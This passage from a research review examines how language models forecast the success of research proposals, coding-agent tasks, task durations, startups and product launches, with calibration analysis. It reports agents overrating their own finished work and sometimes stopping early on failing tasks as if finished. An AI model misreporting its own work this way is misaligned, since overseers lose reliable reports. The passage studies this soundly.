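On the same proposals, the standard prompt without a search approved 98.3% and 92.6%. Ho and colleagues call the agent a modestly better classifier because its macro F1 was 53.7%, compared with 48.8%. But its d′ is only 0.22, compared with 0.67 for the standard prompt and 0.61 for the strict one. These estimates are imprecise because the comparison includes only 108 low-soundness proposals, but they provide no evidence that searching improved discrimination. The gain in macro F1 came from the agent's higher threshold for approval.

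Models may also have memorised the papers, since ICLR publishes both submissions and reviews. Ho and colleagues argue that a model that had memorised the reviews would reject more of the weak proposals, so leakage should make models look less lenient than they are. This holds only if the model has memorised the criticism. If it only recognises a method's name from other papers, it might be more likely to approve the proposal.

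To reduce the risk that models were recalling submissions from training, the researchers separately tested models whose training data ended before September 2025 on submissions from 2026. These models approved 77.5% of the low-soundness proposals, compared with 73.9% for the full set. The comparison may be inexact because the 73.9% figure also averages all 12 models. In another test, the researchers masked method names and other identifying phrases, and the approval rate for low-soundness proposals rose by only about one percentage point. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain the leniency. Models also don't simply approve everything, since GPT-5.4 rejected almost all proposals in which the researchers had planted a gross mismatch between hypothesis and experiment. Instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, made little difference in the one model they compared with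 and without it.

### Ratings compared with later publications

HindSight, the study by Jiang described earlier, replaces raters' opinions with later publications. Llama 3.3-70B wrote its 200 ideas on ten topics in AI, half of them based on existing papers and half from the name of the topic alone. Jiang then collected 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025. A program called SPECTER2 converted every idea and every paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A paper counted as a match if it was among the 20 most similar to the idea and its similarity was at least 0.96, where 1 is the maximum. Each paper had an impact score:

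impact = 0.6 × citations + 0.4 × venue.

The citation score runs from 0 for the least cited paper in the collection to 1 for the most cited. The venue score is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. An idea receives the score of its highest-impact match, or 0 if it has no match.

In practice, the score probably depends mostly on the venue. The median for ideas based on existing papers was 0.403, almost exactly what a conference paper with a citation figure near zero would get. A few extremely popular papers may have pushed the citation figures of all the others close to zero. Ideas in crowded fields also have an advantage, because they have more matches and so a greater chance of matching a conference paper. Ideas based on existing papers had 9.0 matches on average, and the others had 3.3.

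A second model, Qwen3-32B, rated each idea three times on a scale from 1 to 10. Its average overall rating was almost the same for the two groups, 7.44 for ideas based on existing papers and 7.40 for the rest, although their average HindSight scores were 0.297 and 0.119. Within the first group, the correlation between HindSight scores and the model's ratings was −0.29 for novelty, −0.22 for expected impact, −0.08 for overall quality and +0.25 for feasibility. Within the second group, none of the four correlations was statistically significant. Jiang tested eight correlations, and only the one for novelty in the first group remains significant after the usual correction for multiple tests.

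The correlation with novelty results partly from the method, because HindSight gives higher scores to ideas that resemble published work. Jiang calls this "conformity bias" and also acknowledges relying on a single judge model.

The prompt defined expected impact as the idea's significance if it succeeded, so a bold idea can deserve a 9 even if it will probably fail. This makes the rating less of a forecast than it appears. HindSight scores are also on a different scale, so subtracting a score of 0.3 from a rating of 8 would be meaningless. The study therefore cannot measure optimism, but it does suggest that the judge's overall ratings were almost unrelated to what researchers later published.

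Jiang's examples of "overhyped" ideas fit this explanation. Of the 100 ideas based on existing papers, 26 had an above-median overall rating but not an above-median HindSight score, including vague proposals for "holistic frameworks". But 43 of the 100 had above-median ratings and 60 did not have above-median HindSight scores, so about 26 ideas would meet both conditions even if the two measures were unrelated.

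Models' ratings of finished papers correlate somewhat with citations. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.21 between one model's scores and citations over five years, compared with 0.14 for human reviewers. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that human reviewers did better on 126 papers, with a correlation of 0.57 compared with at most 0.38 for a model. The raters in both studies could read the results, so neither comparison tests whether a model can judge a plan before the experiments are run.

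### Choosing the better of two ideas

Pairwise studies use measured experimental results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two methods for getting round a chatbot's safety training. They counted the idea that won on more benchmarks as the better one. They tested models on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea appeared after the training cut-off of GPT-4.1, their main model.

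GPT-4.1 picked the better idea in 51.9% of pairs without special training. Training it on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and letting it search older papers raised this to 77%. Teaching it to write out its reasoning first did not help, perhaps because the example reasoning came from the untrained model, whose arguments were often poor.

Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but their scoring rule makes this hard to judge. Language models often prefer whichever option comes first, so each model saw every pair in both orders and had to be right both times to be scored as correct. A model that guesses separately each time would score 25%, as Mule and colleagues point out, while one that guesses once and keeps its choice would score 50%. GPT-4.1's score of 51.9% could therefore reflect some skill. If it kept its choice in 75% of pairs, it was right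 in 69% of those. Keeping the same choice in 75% of pairs is plausible, because *Ideation Arena* (2026) found that ten of 11 judge models kept their overall choice between two proposals in 71–93% of cases when the order changed. The other, GPT-4o, did so in only 45%.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in language processing, who spent about nine minutes on each judgement. Five experts judged each of 45 difficult pairs, and their majority vote was right in 22 cases (48.9%), compared with 29 (64.4%) for the trained system. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the system runs from about 50% to 78%, so the size of its lead is uncertain. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the experts' accuracy to 60.0%, but this overstates human skill because the researchers chose those experts by their scores on the same pairs. The scoring rule favoured the experts, who could earn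 50% by guessing.

Mule and colleagues got similar results from a much smaller model. They trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, and its accuracy on the 869 test pairs was 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. Only the trained model did better when the gap between the two ideas was large.

The advantage of training largely disappeared in unfamiliar fields. On 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry, all reported in 2024 or later, the trained model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 46.0%. The best version that also wrote out its reasoning reached 49.1%. Some of the drop may be due to the change of subject and some to the dates, because the original training and test pairs covered the same years, and the underlying model might already have read about the older results.

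Jaffe and Sherburn tested a related skill by having models design a series of experiments, which a second model always carried out. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing time on average (a ratio of 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Models can therefore tell promising experiments from weak ones well enough to be useful, at least in machine learning.

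A model's choices between two ideas, like any ranking, cannot show whether it is optimistic. A model that picks the wrong idea overrates it and underrates the other by the same amount, so the average signed error is always zero.

Comparisons between a new idea and an existing method are the exception, because they can reveal optimism. Wen and colleagues tested their system on 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with its baseline, and it was right in 21 cases (63.6%). If 12 of the ideas actually beat their baselines, the system could have reached that accuracy by predicting 20 improvements, 10 of them correctly, or by predicting 4, 2 of them correctly. It would be 24 percentage points too optimistic in the first case and 24 points too pessimistic in the second. Measuring optimism here requires only two more numbers: how often the system chose the new idea and how often the new idea won.

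Many research agents now rely on comparisons. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) argues that comparing two ideas is easier and more reliable than scoring one. Its model learns to write better ideas by being rewarded for the share of competing ideas that each one beats. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent that predicted results before running experiments converged six times as fast as one that ran everything, and performed 6% better.

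The agent in *Rehearse* (2026) proposes five changes to a machine-learning program, has a model compare every pair in both orders, and runs only the top-ranked candidates. This takes 20 comparisons and always produces a winner, even if all five changes would make the program worse. Adding the unchanged program as a sixth candidate would take 30 comparisons but would also show how often the model expects a change to help. Asking the model to predict the new score would also show how large an improvement it expects, as Bansal and colleagues did for 288 ideas.

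## Predicting whether an AI agent will complete its task

Software tasks avoid many of the problems that make research proposals hard to study. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands until it stops or reports that a task is finished. Each benchmark task describes a fault or missing feature, and tests check the agent's changes to the program. An attempt often takes only minutes, and the tests score every attempt. Researchers can let the agent try every task, including those with poor forecasts, so no outcomes are missing because a plan was rejected. The result also can't be in the evaluator's training data, because the attempt hasn't happened yet.

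Another reason to use coding tasks, according to *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), is that tests avoid the noise of a second language model judging the result. Tests can still be wrong, though, and if they reject some correct solutions, the measured success rate will be too low and the evaluator will look more optimistic than it is.

The plan here is to give a particular task to a particular agent, so a forecast can be wrong about the task's difficulty or the agent's ability.

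### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult changes to real programs. A typical solution changes about 107 lines in four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and separate agents built on the same models estimated the chance of success.

Before the coding agent started, the estimating agent could read the task and the program's files and history, but it couldn't run or change any code. During the work, it saw what the coding agent had done so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished change, called a patch, and could explore the altered program. The table gives the average estimates.

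| Model | Tasks solved | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates made before the work began come closest to judging a plan. They were 35 points too high for GPT, 77 for Gemini and 37 for Claude, far more than chance could explain.

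The doubt about whether GPT's estimates were informative also applies to Claude and Gemini. Before the work, the AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude (95% interval 0.49 to 0.78) and 0.53 for Gemini. After the work, it was 0.58 for GPT (0.46 to 0.70), 0.55 for Claude (0.42 to 0.67) and 0.51 for Gemini. All three models did slightly better before seeing the patch, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance.

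Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The first estimate of its chance of success was 45%, because the solution depended on the exact name of an option that the agent could not look up. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

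The estimates contained little information, judging by their Brier scores. Predicting each model's own success rate for every task would score 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The models' estimates before the work scored 0.33, 0.77 and 0.34. Subtracting the squared signed error to remove the effect of optimism leaves about 0.21, 0.18 and 0.20. GPT's estimates would then have been slightly better than predicting its success rate every time, and the other two models' would have been about as good.

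*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses a more practical measure, an agent's success rate when it attempts only the half of the tasks with the highest early estimates of success. If GPT's estimates follow the normal model from signal detection theory, with an AUROC of 0.62, selecting tasks this way would raise its success rate from 35% to about 43%.

Asking several models wouldn't have helped much. Before the agent started work, all three models predicted the same result for 87% of the tasks, counting an estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. Only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

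Claude's estimates fell as the work went on, and by the 75% checkpoint they were 10 points too low, the reversal mentioned earlier. With 100 tasks, an error of that size is only just distinguishable from chance, but the fall itself was large and occurred on 97% of the tasks. The size of the fall did not help to identify failures. Between the first and last checkpoints, the estimates fell by an average of 46 points for tasks that the agent went on to solve and 38 points for the others, so an operator who stopped the runs with the largest falls would have tended to stop runs that were going to succeed.

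When the patch was complete, Claude's average estimate was back at 61%. On attempts at the same tasks, Claude was therefore 37 points too optimistic, then 10 points too pessimistic, then 34 points too optimistic. Kaddour and colleagues describe overconfidence in all their results, but the 10-point underestimate is an exception. A figure for a model's optimism is incomplete without a note of when the model gave its estimate.

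### A prompt to look for bugs

In another test, Kaddour and colleagues told the agent reviewing a finished patch to search for bugs, edge cases and gaps before estimating the chance that the patch was correct. This lowered the average estimate from 73% to 61% for GPT, from 77% to 62% for Gemini and from 61% to 47% for Claude, but all three were still at least 20 percentage points too high. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

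Sometimes the search found a real fault, as it did in a failed patch that was meant to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier for each book. The standard reviewer saw a sensible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later step would drop the identifier from the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

A lower average estimate may mean only that the reviewer became stricter, as with the strict prompt in SoundnessBench. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for correct and faulty patches.

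| Model | Fall for correct patches | Fall for faulty patches | AUROC, standard prompt | AUROC, bug-finding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

GPT's estimates fell by nearly the same amount for correct and faulty patches, so the prompt only made the reviewer stricter. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further for faulty patches, as they should if the reviewer found real problems. But neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), and Gemini had only 22 correct patches.

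Using the lower of the estimates made before and after the work also reduced optimism without making the models much better at telling successes from failures. It cut GPT's signed error from +39 points to +29 and Claude's from +34 to +26, but their AUROCs, 0.57 and 0.54, were almost the same as for the standard review.

### Recalibration and the missing held-out tasks

For GPT, recalibration did better than the bug-finding prompt. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which replaces each estimate s with

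corrected estimate = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bs)),

where a and b are the values that best fit the observed successes and failures. This reduced the expected calibration error of the standard reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt.

The figure of 0.01 probably overstates the benefit, because Kaddour and colleagues do not mention testing the formula on tasks they had not used to fit it. Fitting a and b to a set of outcomes makes the average corrected estimate equal the success rate in that set. GPT's reviews barely distinguished correct patches from faulty ones, so the fitted curve would be almost flat and would give most tasks about a 35% chance of success. Most tasks would then fall into the same bin, where the fit itself makes the error close to zero.

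If the researchers had instead fitted the formula to 50 tasks and tested it on the other 50, chance differences between the success rates of the two halves would have produced an average error of about 0.08. That is still far below 0.30, so the main conclusion holds. For GPT, a simple correction could do everything the longer and more expensive review did, and do it better. A stronger test would follow *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, which fits every part of its correction without using the test tasks.

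A low calibration error is also weak evidence that predictions are useful. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) recalibrated the confidence of older code-writing models on BigCodeBench, a set of short Python tasks. Their Brier scores improved greatly, but their predictions were still hardly better than giving the overall success rate for every task.

### Do agents favour their own patches?

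The reviewing agents judged patches from their own model, so they might have favoured familiar work. To check this, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, which looks like self-preference, but Gemini also scored GPT's patches higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%.

A simpler reading is that both reviewers rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini's. GPT's patches also had a 13-point higher success rate on the full set of tasks, so some of the difference in ratings may be justified. Self-preference does not explain the optimism, because both models were also too optimistic about each other's patches. The check did not include Claude.

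### Choosing which tasks to attempt

Optimistic forecasts can lead to poor decisions if an agent uses them to choose what to attempt. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether experience of failure would correct the forecasts and improve these decisions.

Barkan and colleagues first tested forecasts alone, asking models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning for this experiment so that no model could solve a task before giving its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt warned that an unsuccessful attempt would be a very costly mistake. The error shrank with each more capable Claude model but showed no trend in the other two families. Most models could tell the tasks they could solve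 from those they couldn't better than chance.

Next, they offered each model nine contracts in a row, and repeated this with 512 different sequences. For each contract the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted contract earned $1 if the code passed the tests and cost $1 if it failed. Half of the contracts were for tasks that the model could solve, so the expected profit per contract was

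½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted).

Accepting every task earns nothing on average. Accepting 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones earns 20 cents per contract, and accepting all of the solvable tasks and none of the unsolvable ones earns 50 cents.

Experience helped only some models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved substantially. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate or its forecasts, and its profit stayed near zero. Even at the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was still above the true rate of 50%.

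Barkan and colleagues attribute the higher profits mainly to fewer acceptances, since the models' AUROCs improved only a little. But declining contracts at random would lower both shares in the formula equally and earn nothing. The profitable models must already have had some ability to recognise tasks they could not solve, and they profited from it once their approval threshold rose.

The experiment probably overstates how much models can learn from failure alone. Barkan and colleagues instructed the models to treat an earlier failed contract as a sign of overconfidence and to be more careful afterwards. The tasks a model could solve were also unusually easy to tell from those it couldn't, because nearly all the tasks were ones that every model had solved or every model had failed. However, a model that declined a contract never learned whether it could have solved the task, so the more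 cautious models had less experience to learn from.

The decisions were mostly consistent with the forecasts. Each model accepted a contract when its stated chance of success was above a fairly stable threshold, and Barkan and colleagues conclude that the poor decisions came from the forecasts and not from how the models used them. The models were also risk-averse, but not enough to fully offset their overestimates. For example, an agent that requires a 60% chance of success but overestimates every chance by 20 points will accept tasks with a true chance of 40%, and lose an average of 20 cents on each of those. However, each model wrote its forecast and then its decision in the same reply, so it may simply have matched the decision to the forecast.

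Longer tasks gave similar results. Ten models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which is related to SWE-bench Pro but easier. Each model could run up to 70 commands per task and made a new forecast after each one. All ten were too optimistic. The Claude Sonnet models' overoptimism grew as they worked, and only GPT-4o's decreased much. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the rest.

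The Sonnet models' forecasts rose, whereas Kaddour and colleagues found that those of Claude Opus 4.5 fell. The two studies used different models, tasks and evaluators. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues used a separate agent instructed to look for signs of confusion. Neither study shows which of these differences explains the opposite trends.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents were too optimistic about success. Their stated confidence exceeded their success rate with all three methods tested, although the confidence scores were still useful for ranking.

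### Newer models and better work

As agents improve, they may go from overrating their work to underrating it. In preliminary studies for *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rate their own finished work from 0 to 100. The tasks came from ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled version and documentation, and hidden tests then score the copy. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated their work about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, and gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several programs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points.

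Opus 5 may not be a better judge of its work than the others. Its average score on these tasks was 96.8%, compared with 82.0% for Sol, so it could overrate itself by at most 3.2 points on average but underrate itself by much more. On one of the few tasks that went badly, rebuilding the PHP programming language, Opus 5 and Sol both gave themselves about 70%, when their real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

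The same could happen to forecasts made before the work starts. An evaluator that gives every task a 70% chance of success is 35 points too optimistic about an agent that solves 35% of its tasks, and 20 points too pessimistic about one that solves 90%. The errors that Kaddour and colleagues measured therefore apply to those models on those difficult tasks, and a more capable agent could reverse their sign even if it made forecasts in the same way.

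### How long the task will take

Recent agents mostly overestimate how long their own tasks will take, which counts as pessimism about the plan. People usually make the opposite error and underestimate the time, a tendency known as the planning fallacy.

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how long they would take to complete each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or summarising a document. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Two small open models underestimated, with medians of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration. The paper's headline finding that models overestimate by a factor of four to seven therefore applies only to the two larger models.

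GPT-5 also overestimated how long it would take on six longer tasks that required tools, such as building a web page or a set of tests. Its estimates were 5.9 to 26 times the actual times, which ranged from 41 to 75 seconds. GPT-4o greatly overestimated the time for two tasks that ended within 12 seconds, but underestimated it for three of the four that ran for about ten minutes.

Newer models still overestimate how long tasks will take, though some do so by less. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko collected 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to automated research. They asked each agent how long a task would take, then timed it on the same task in a separate session without a time limit. The typical ratio in this table is the geometric mean of forecast time divided by actual runtime, which suits durations that range from seconds to many hours.

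| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Typical ratio of forecast to runtime | Median forecast | Median runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | about 3 | 15 minutes | 6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 1.4 | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 1.3 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |

Individual forecasts were less accurate than these ratios suggest, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out in the ratios. Fable's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 in either direction, Astra's by 2.9 and Sol's by 3.8.

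One possible explanation is that models learn durations from text about human work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that models make some allowance for the difference between human and agent speed. In an earlier study, Claude Fable 5's estimates for a skilled professional were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Human effort is also a poor guide to which tasks need the most work from an agent. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that experts' difficulty ratings of 500 coding tasks were only weakly related to the amount of text that agents processed on each.

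An agent's forecasts can also look accurate by coincidence. On ProgramBench, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted about an hour and a half for most tasks, whatever their size. Opus 4.8 worked for 85 minutes on average, so its average forecast of 99 minutes was close. GPT-5.5 worked for only 17.5 minutes on average, and its average forecast of 72 minutes was about four times that.

These runtimes measure how long an agent worked, which may be less than it needed to succeed. Sol often stopped after about 30 minutes on ProgramBench tasks, including some where its program failed many of the tests. If an agent stops because it wrongly treats a task as finished, a reasonable forecast of the time required will look too long, and its forecast of success will look too high. Early stopping could contribute to both errors, but it can't explain all of the overestimates of time. GPT-5 completed all six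 of Garikaparthi's longer tasks and still overestimated the time for each by a factor of at least 5.9.

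## Forecasts of ventures and policies

Ventures and policies take far longer than coding tasks to produce a result, and investors and governments usually fund or enact only the ones they like. Studies of language models in these fields therefore rely mostly on past company records and preregistered trials. The direction of error varies across these studies. The same model can approve too many ventures in one study and too few in another, depending on the prompt, the information supplied and the share of ventures that succeed.

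### Approvals compared with successes

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on predicting whether each of 9,000 founders of US startups would succeed, based on anonymised profiles of their education, jobs and earlier company sales. The 810 founders (9%) counted as successful had companies that were sold or listed on a stock market at a value above $500 million, or that raised more than $500 million. The unsuccessful founders had raised between $100,000 and $4 million, then had no sale, listing or substantial further funding within eight years. A company that sold for $100 million fits neither definition, so the benchmark mostly contrasts extreme successes with clear disappointments.

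The results table gives each model's precision, the share of approved founders who succeeded, and its recall, the share of successful founders it approved. Recall is another name for the hit rate. Neither figure shows whether a model approved too many founders, but their ratio does. If a model approves A founders, S founders succeed, and H founders are in both groups, then

precision = H/A and recall = H/S,

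so

recall/precision = A/S.

A ratio above 1 means the model approved more founders than succeeded. GPT-4o's ratio is 16.2/29.1, or 0.56, so it approved 56 founders for every 100 who succeeded. It approved about 5% of all founders, which is the ratio multiplied by the 9% base rate. If a "yes" counts as a forecast of 100% and a "no" as 0%, GPT-4o's signed error is −4 percentage points.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Approvals per success | Founders approved |
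|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 0.08 | 0.7% |
| o3 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 0.17 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.6% | 8.4% | 0.22 | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.5% | 10.1% | 0.34 | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 0.56 | 5.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16.9% | 48.6% | 2.9 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 3.4 | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 5.5 | 49% |

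The ratios are approximate because the published figures are averages over six groups of 1,500 founders. Six models approved too few founders and three approved too many. According to the results for the separate groups, Gemini 2.5 Flash approved about half of the 9,000 founders, and DeepSeek-V3 approved 42.

A low ratio does not prove that a model is pessimistic. Suppose a well-calibrated evaluator gives a tenth of the founders a 45% chance of success and the rest 5%. Its mean forecast is 9%, which matches the actual success rate, so it has no signed error. But if it approves only founders who are more likely to succeed than fail, it approves nobody, and its ratio is 0.

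Precision, the share of approved founders who succeeded, helps to interpret the low ratios. If "yes" means that success is more likely than not, at least half of the approved founders should succeed. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 meet that standard, so their few approvals are compatible with good calibration. Only 29% of the founders GPT-4o approved succeeded, so by this reading it was too optimistic about them, even though it approved too few founders overall. GPT-4o might instead have applied an investor's threshold, under which a 29% chance is acceptable if the potential return is very large. Chen and colleagues do not print their prediction prompt, so it is unclear which threshold the models should have applied.

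The ratio also differs from the criterion c, which measures how readily an evaluator approves plans. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved more than three founders for each success, but its c is about +0.18, which is slightly conservative. Both can be true because the data contain ten failures for every success. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 72% of the failures, but the 28% it approved still greatly outnumbered all the successful founders.

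### A lower success rate can reverse the sign

Chen and colleagues set the success rate at 9% to make their results more stable. They put the real rate among comparable startups at 1.9%, and warn against applying the benchmark figures directly to real investing. The warning matters for the sign of the error as well as for accuracy. If b is the base rate, the ratio can also be written as

approvals per success = recall + false-positive rate × (1 − b)/b.

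GPT-4o's false-positive rate was about 3.9%. At a base rate of 9%, the formula gives the table's ratio of 0.56. If recall and the false-positive rate stay the same and the base rate falls to 1.9%, the ratio rises to about 2.2. GPT-4o would then approve more than twice as many founders as succeed, without changing its answer about any individual founder. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratio would rise from 5.5 to about 25.

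The same reversal appears in *Policy Induction* (Mu, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4o-mini at two success rates with the same written rules for judging founders. The model approved too few founders at the higher rate and too many at the lower one. In eight test sets, each with 100 successful founders and 1,000 unsuccessful ones, precision and recall imply about 300 approvals for 800 successes, a ratio of 0.38. In four sets, each with 40 successes and 2,000 failures, they imply about 209 approvals for 160 successes, a ratio of 1.3.

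An evaluator can adjust its threshold only if it has the base rate, which Mu and colleagues' prompt for these predictions did not supply. A company that tests an evaluator on a balanced sample of past successes and failures could conclude that the evaluator is too strict, then find that it approves far too many real applicants.

### The same models with different prompts

Mu and colleagues also tested three of the VCBench models without any written rules. The founder data came from similar sources, and the success rate was almost the same, at 9.1%. All three models erred in the opposite direction.

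| Model | Approvals per success, VCBench | Approvals per success, Mu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 2.5 |
| o3 | 0.17 | 2.8 |

One difference is the amount of information. Mu and colleagues removed the names of founders and companies but otherwise supplied fuller profiles, whereas Chen and colleagues also removed dates and the names of universities and employers, and grouped some other details into ranges. Fuller profiles may not be the whole explanation. When Chen and colleagues hid only the founder's name, GPT-4o's ratio fell from 0.56 to 0.44 and o3's rose from 0.17 to 0.40, but both models still approved too few founders. Hiding only the name also made it easier for a model to recognise a founder and recall the outcome.

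The wording of the question is another possible cause. Mu and colleagues told the model it was a venture capital expert and asked for a one-word answer, "True" or "False", on whether the founder would succeed. Giving the same model the same profiles with both prompts would separate the two explanations.

Written rules also greatly changed the number of approvals. In a set of 1,100 founders, 100 of them successful, GPT-4o-mini approved about 387 without rules. A model then drafted an initial set of rules from 20 successes and 20 failures, and experts edited it. These rules listed desirable features such as advanced degrees, industry experience and earlier ventures, and they cut approvals to about 61. Sensitivity (d′) rose only from 0.50 to 0.59, so most of the drop came from a stricter threshold for approval.

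Mu and colleagues then had a model revise the rules repeatedly, and kept the versions that scored best on a measure that rewards precision. With the best version, the model approved about 31 founders in the same test. Its d′ across all eight test sets was about 0.97, so these rules did help it distinguish stronger founders from weaker ones. But it approved far fewer founders than succeeded, which a precision-based score encourages.

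More information can increase optimism too. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) examines a different kind of prediction, in which GPT-4.1 estimated the chance that a learner would complete the next step of a problem correctly. The model's estimates were on average 32.5 percentage points too high with a short prompt and 46.8 points too high when the prompt included more context. The correlation between estimates and results was almost zero with the short prompt and only 0.10 with the longer one.

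### Probabilities for product launches

Probability forecasts avoid the uncertainty about what a "yes" means. *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) collected 67,292 launches from Product Hunt, a website where users vote on new products, and tracked whether the company raised a Series A, usually its first large round of investment, within 18 months of the launch. Only 528 launches (0.78%) were followed by a Series A in that time.

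They tested three Gemini models on 6,753 of the launches, 53 of which were successes. The prompt gave 11 facts about each launch, such as its category, number of votes and daily rank, but not the product's name or description. It also stated that only 0.78% of launches lead to a Series A within 18 months.

| Model | Mean forecast | Signed error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | +0.5 points | 0.70 |
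| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.5% | −0.3 points | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.5% | −0.3 points | 0.73 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was too optimistic, and the two newer models were too pessimistic. Ihlamur and colleagues call these errors overconfidence and underconfidence, but their comparison of the mean forecast with the base rate measures optimism. The standard error of the success rate is about 0.11 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain any of the three errors.

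When success is this rare, a report should give the ratio of the average forecast to the true rate as well as the difference between them. An error of half a percentage point is much smaller than the errors of 35 points or more that Kaddour and colleagues found for coding tasks, but it can be large relative to a low success rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average forecast was 1.7 times the true rate, so an investor who used it to estimate the number of future Series A rounds would expect 70% too many.

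The models were given the base rate, so this is a weak test of what they would have predicted without it. A model that repeated 0.78% for every launch would have had almost no signed error. The errors show how far the models' forecasts moved from that figure after they read about each launch. Ihlamur and colleagues speculate that later training made Gemini 3 Flash overcorrect for earlier overconfidence, but they did not test this.

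These results also confirm that verdicts can hide whether a model's forecasts are too high or too low. The models' forecasts rarely exceeded 50%, and with that as the approval threshold, none of the three would have approved any launches. Gemini 2.5 Flash would look as pessimistic as possible if judged by its number of approvals, even though its average forecast was too high.

The recorded success rate is probably too low. Ihlamur and colleagues matched launches to funding records by web address, and about 80% of launches with working websites had no match. They counted these launches as failures, although some of the companies may have raised money. If the records missed about 40% of the real successes, the true rate would be 1.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's average forecast would be correct. The base rate in the prompt would then also be too low, so a model that relied on it would match the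 records but underestimate the true rate.

Market conditions can also change whether forecasts look optimistic or pessimistic. In the public data, 1.29% of launches from 2020 led to a Series A, compared with 0.50% from 2022, after investment had fallen. Forecasting the overall rate of 0.78% for every launch would have been about 0.5 percentage points too pessimistic for 2020 and 0.3 points too optimistic for 2022. An evaluator tested only on launches from a boom may therefore seem cautious because of the market rather than because of how it judges products.

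### Crowdfunding and clinical trials

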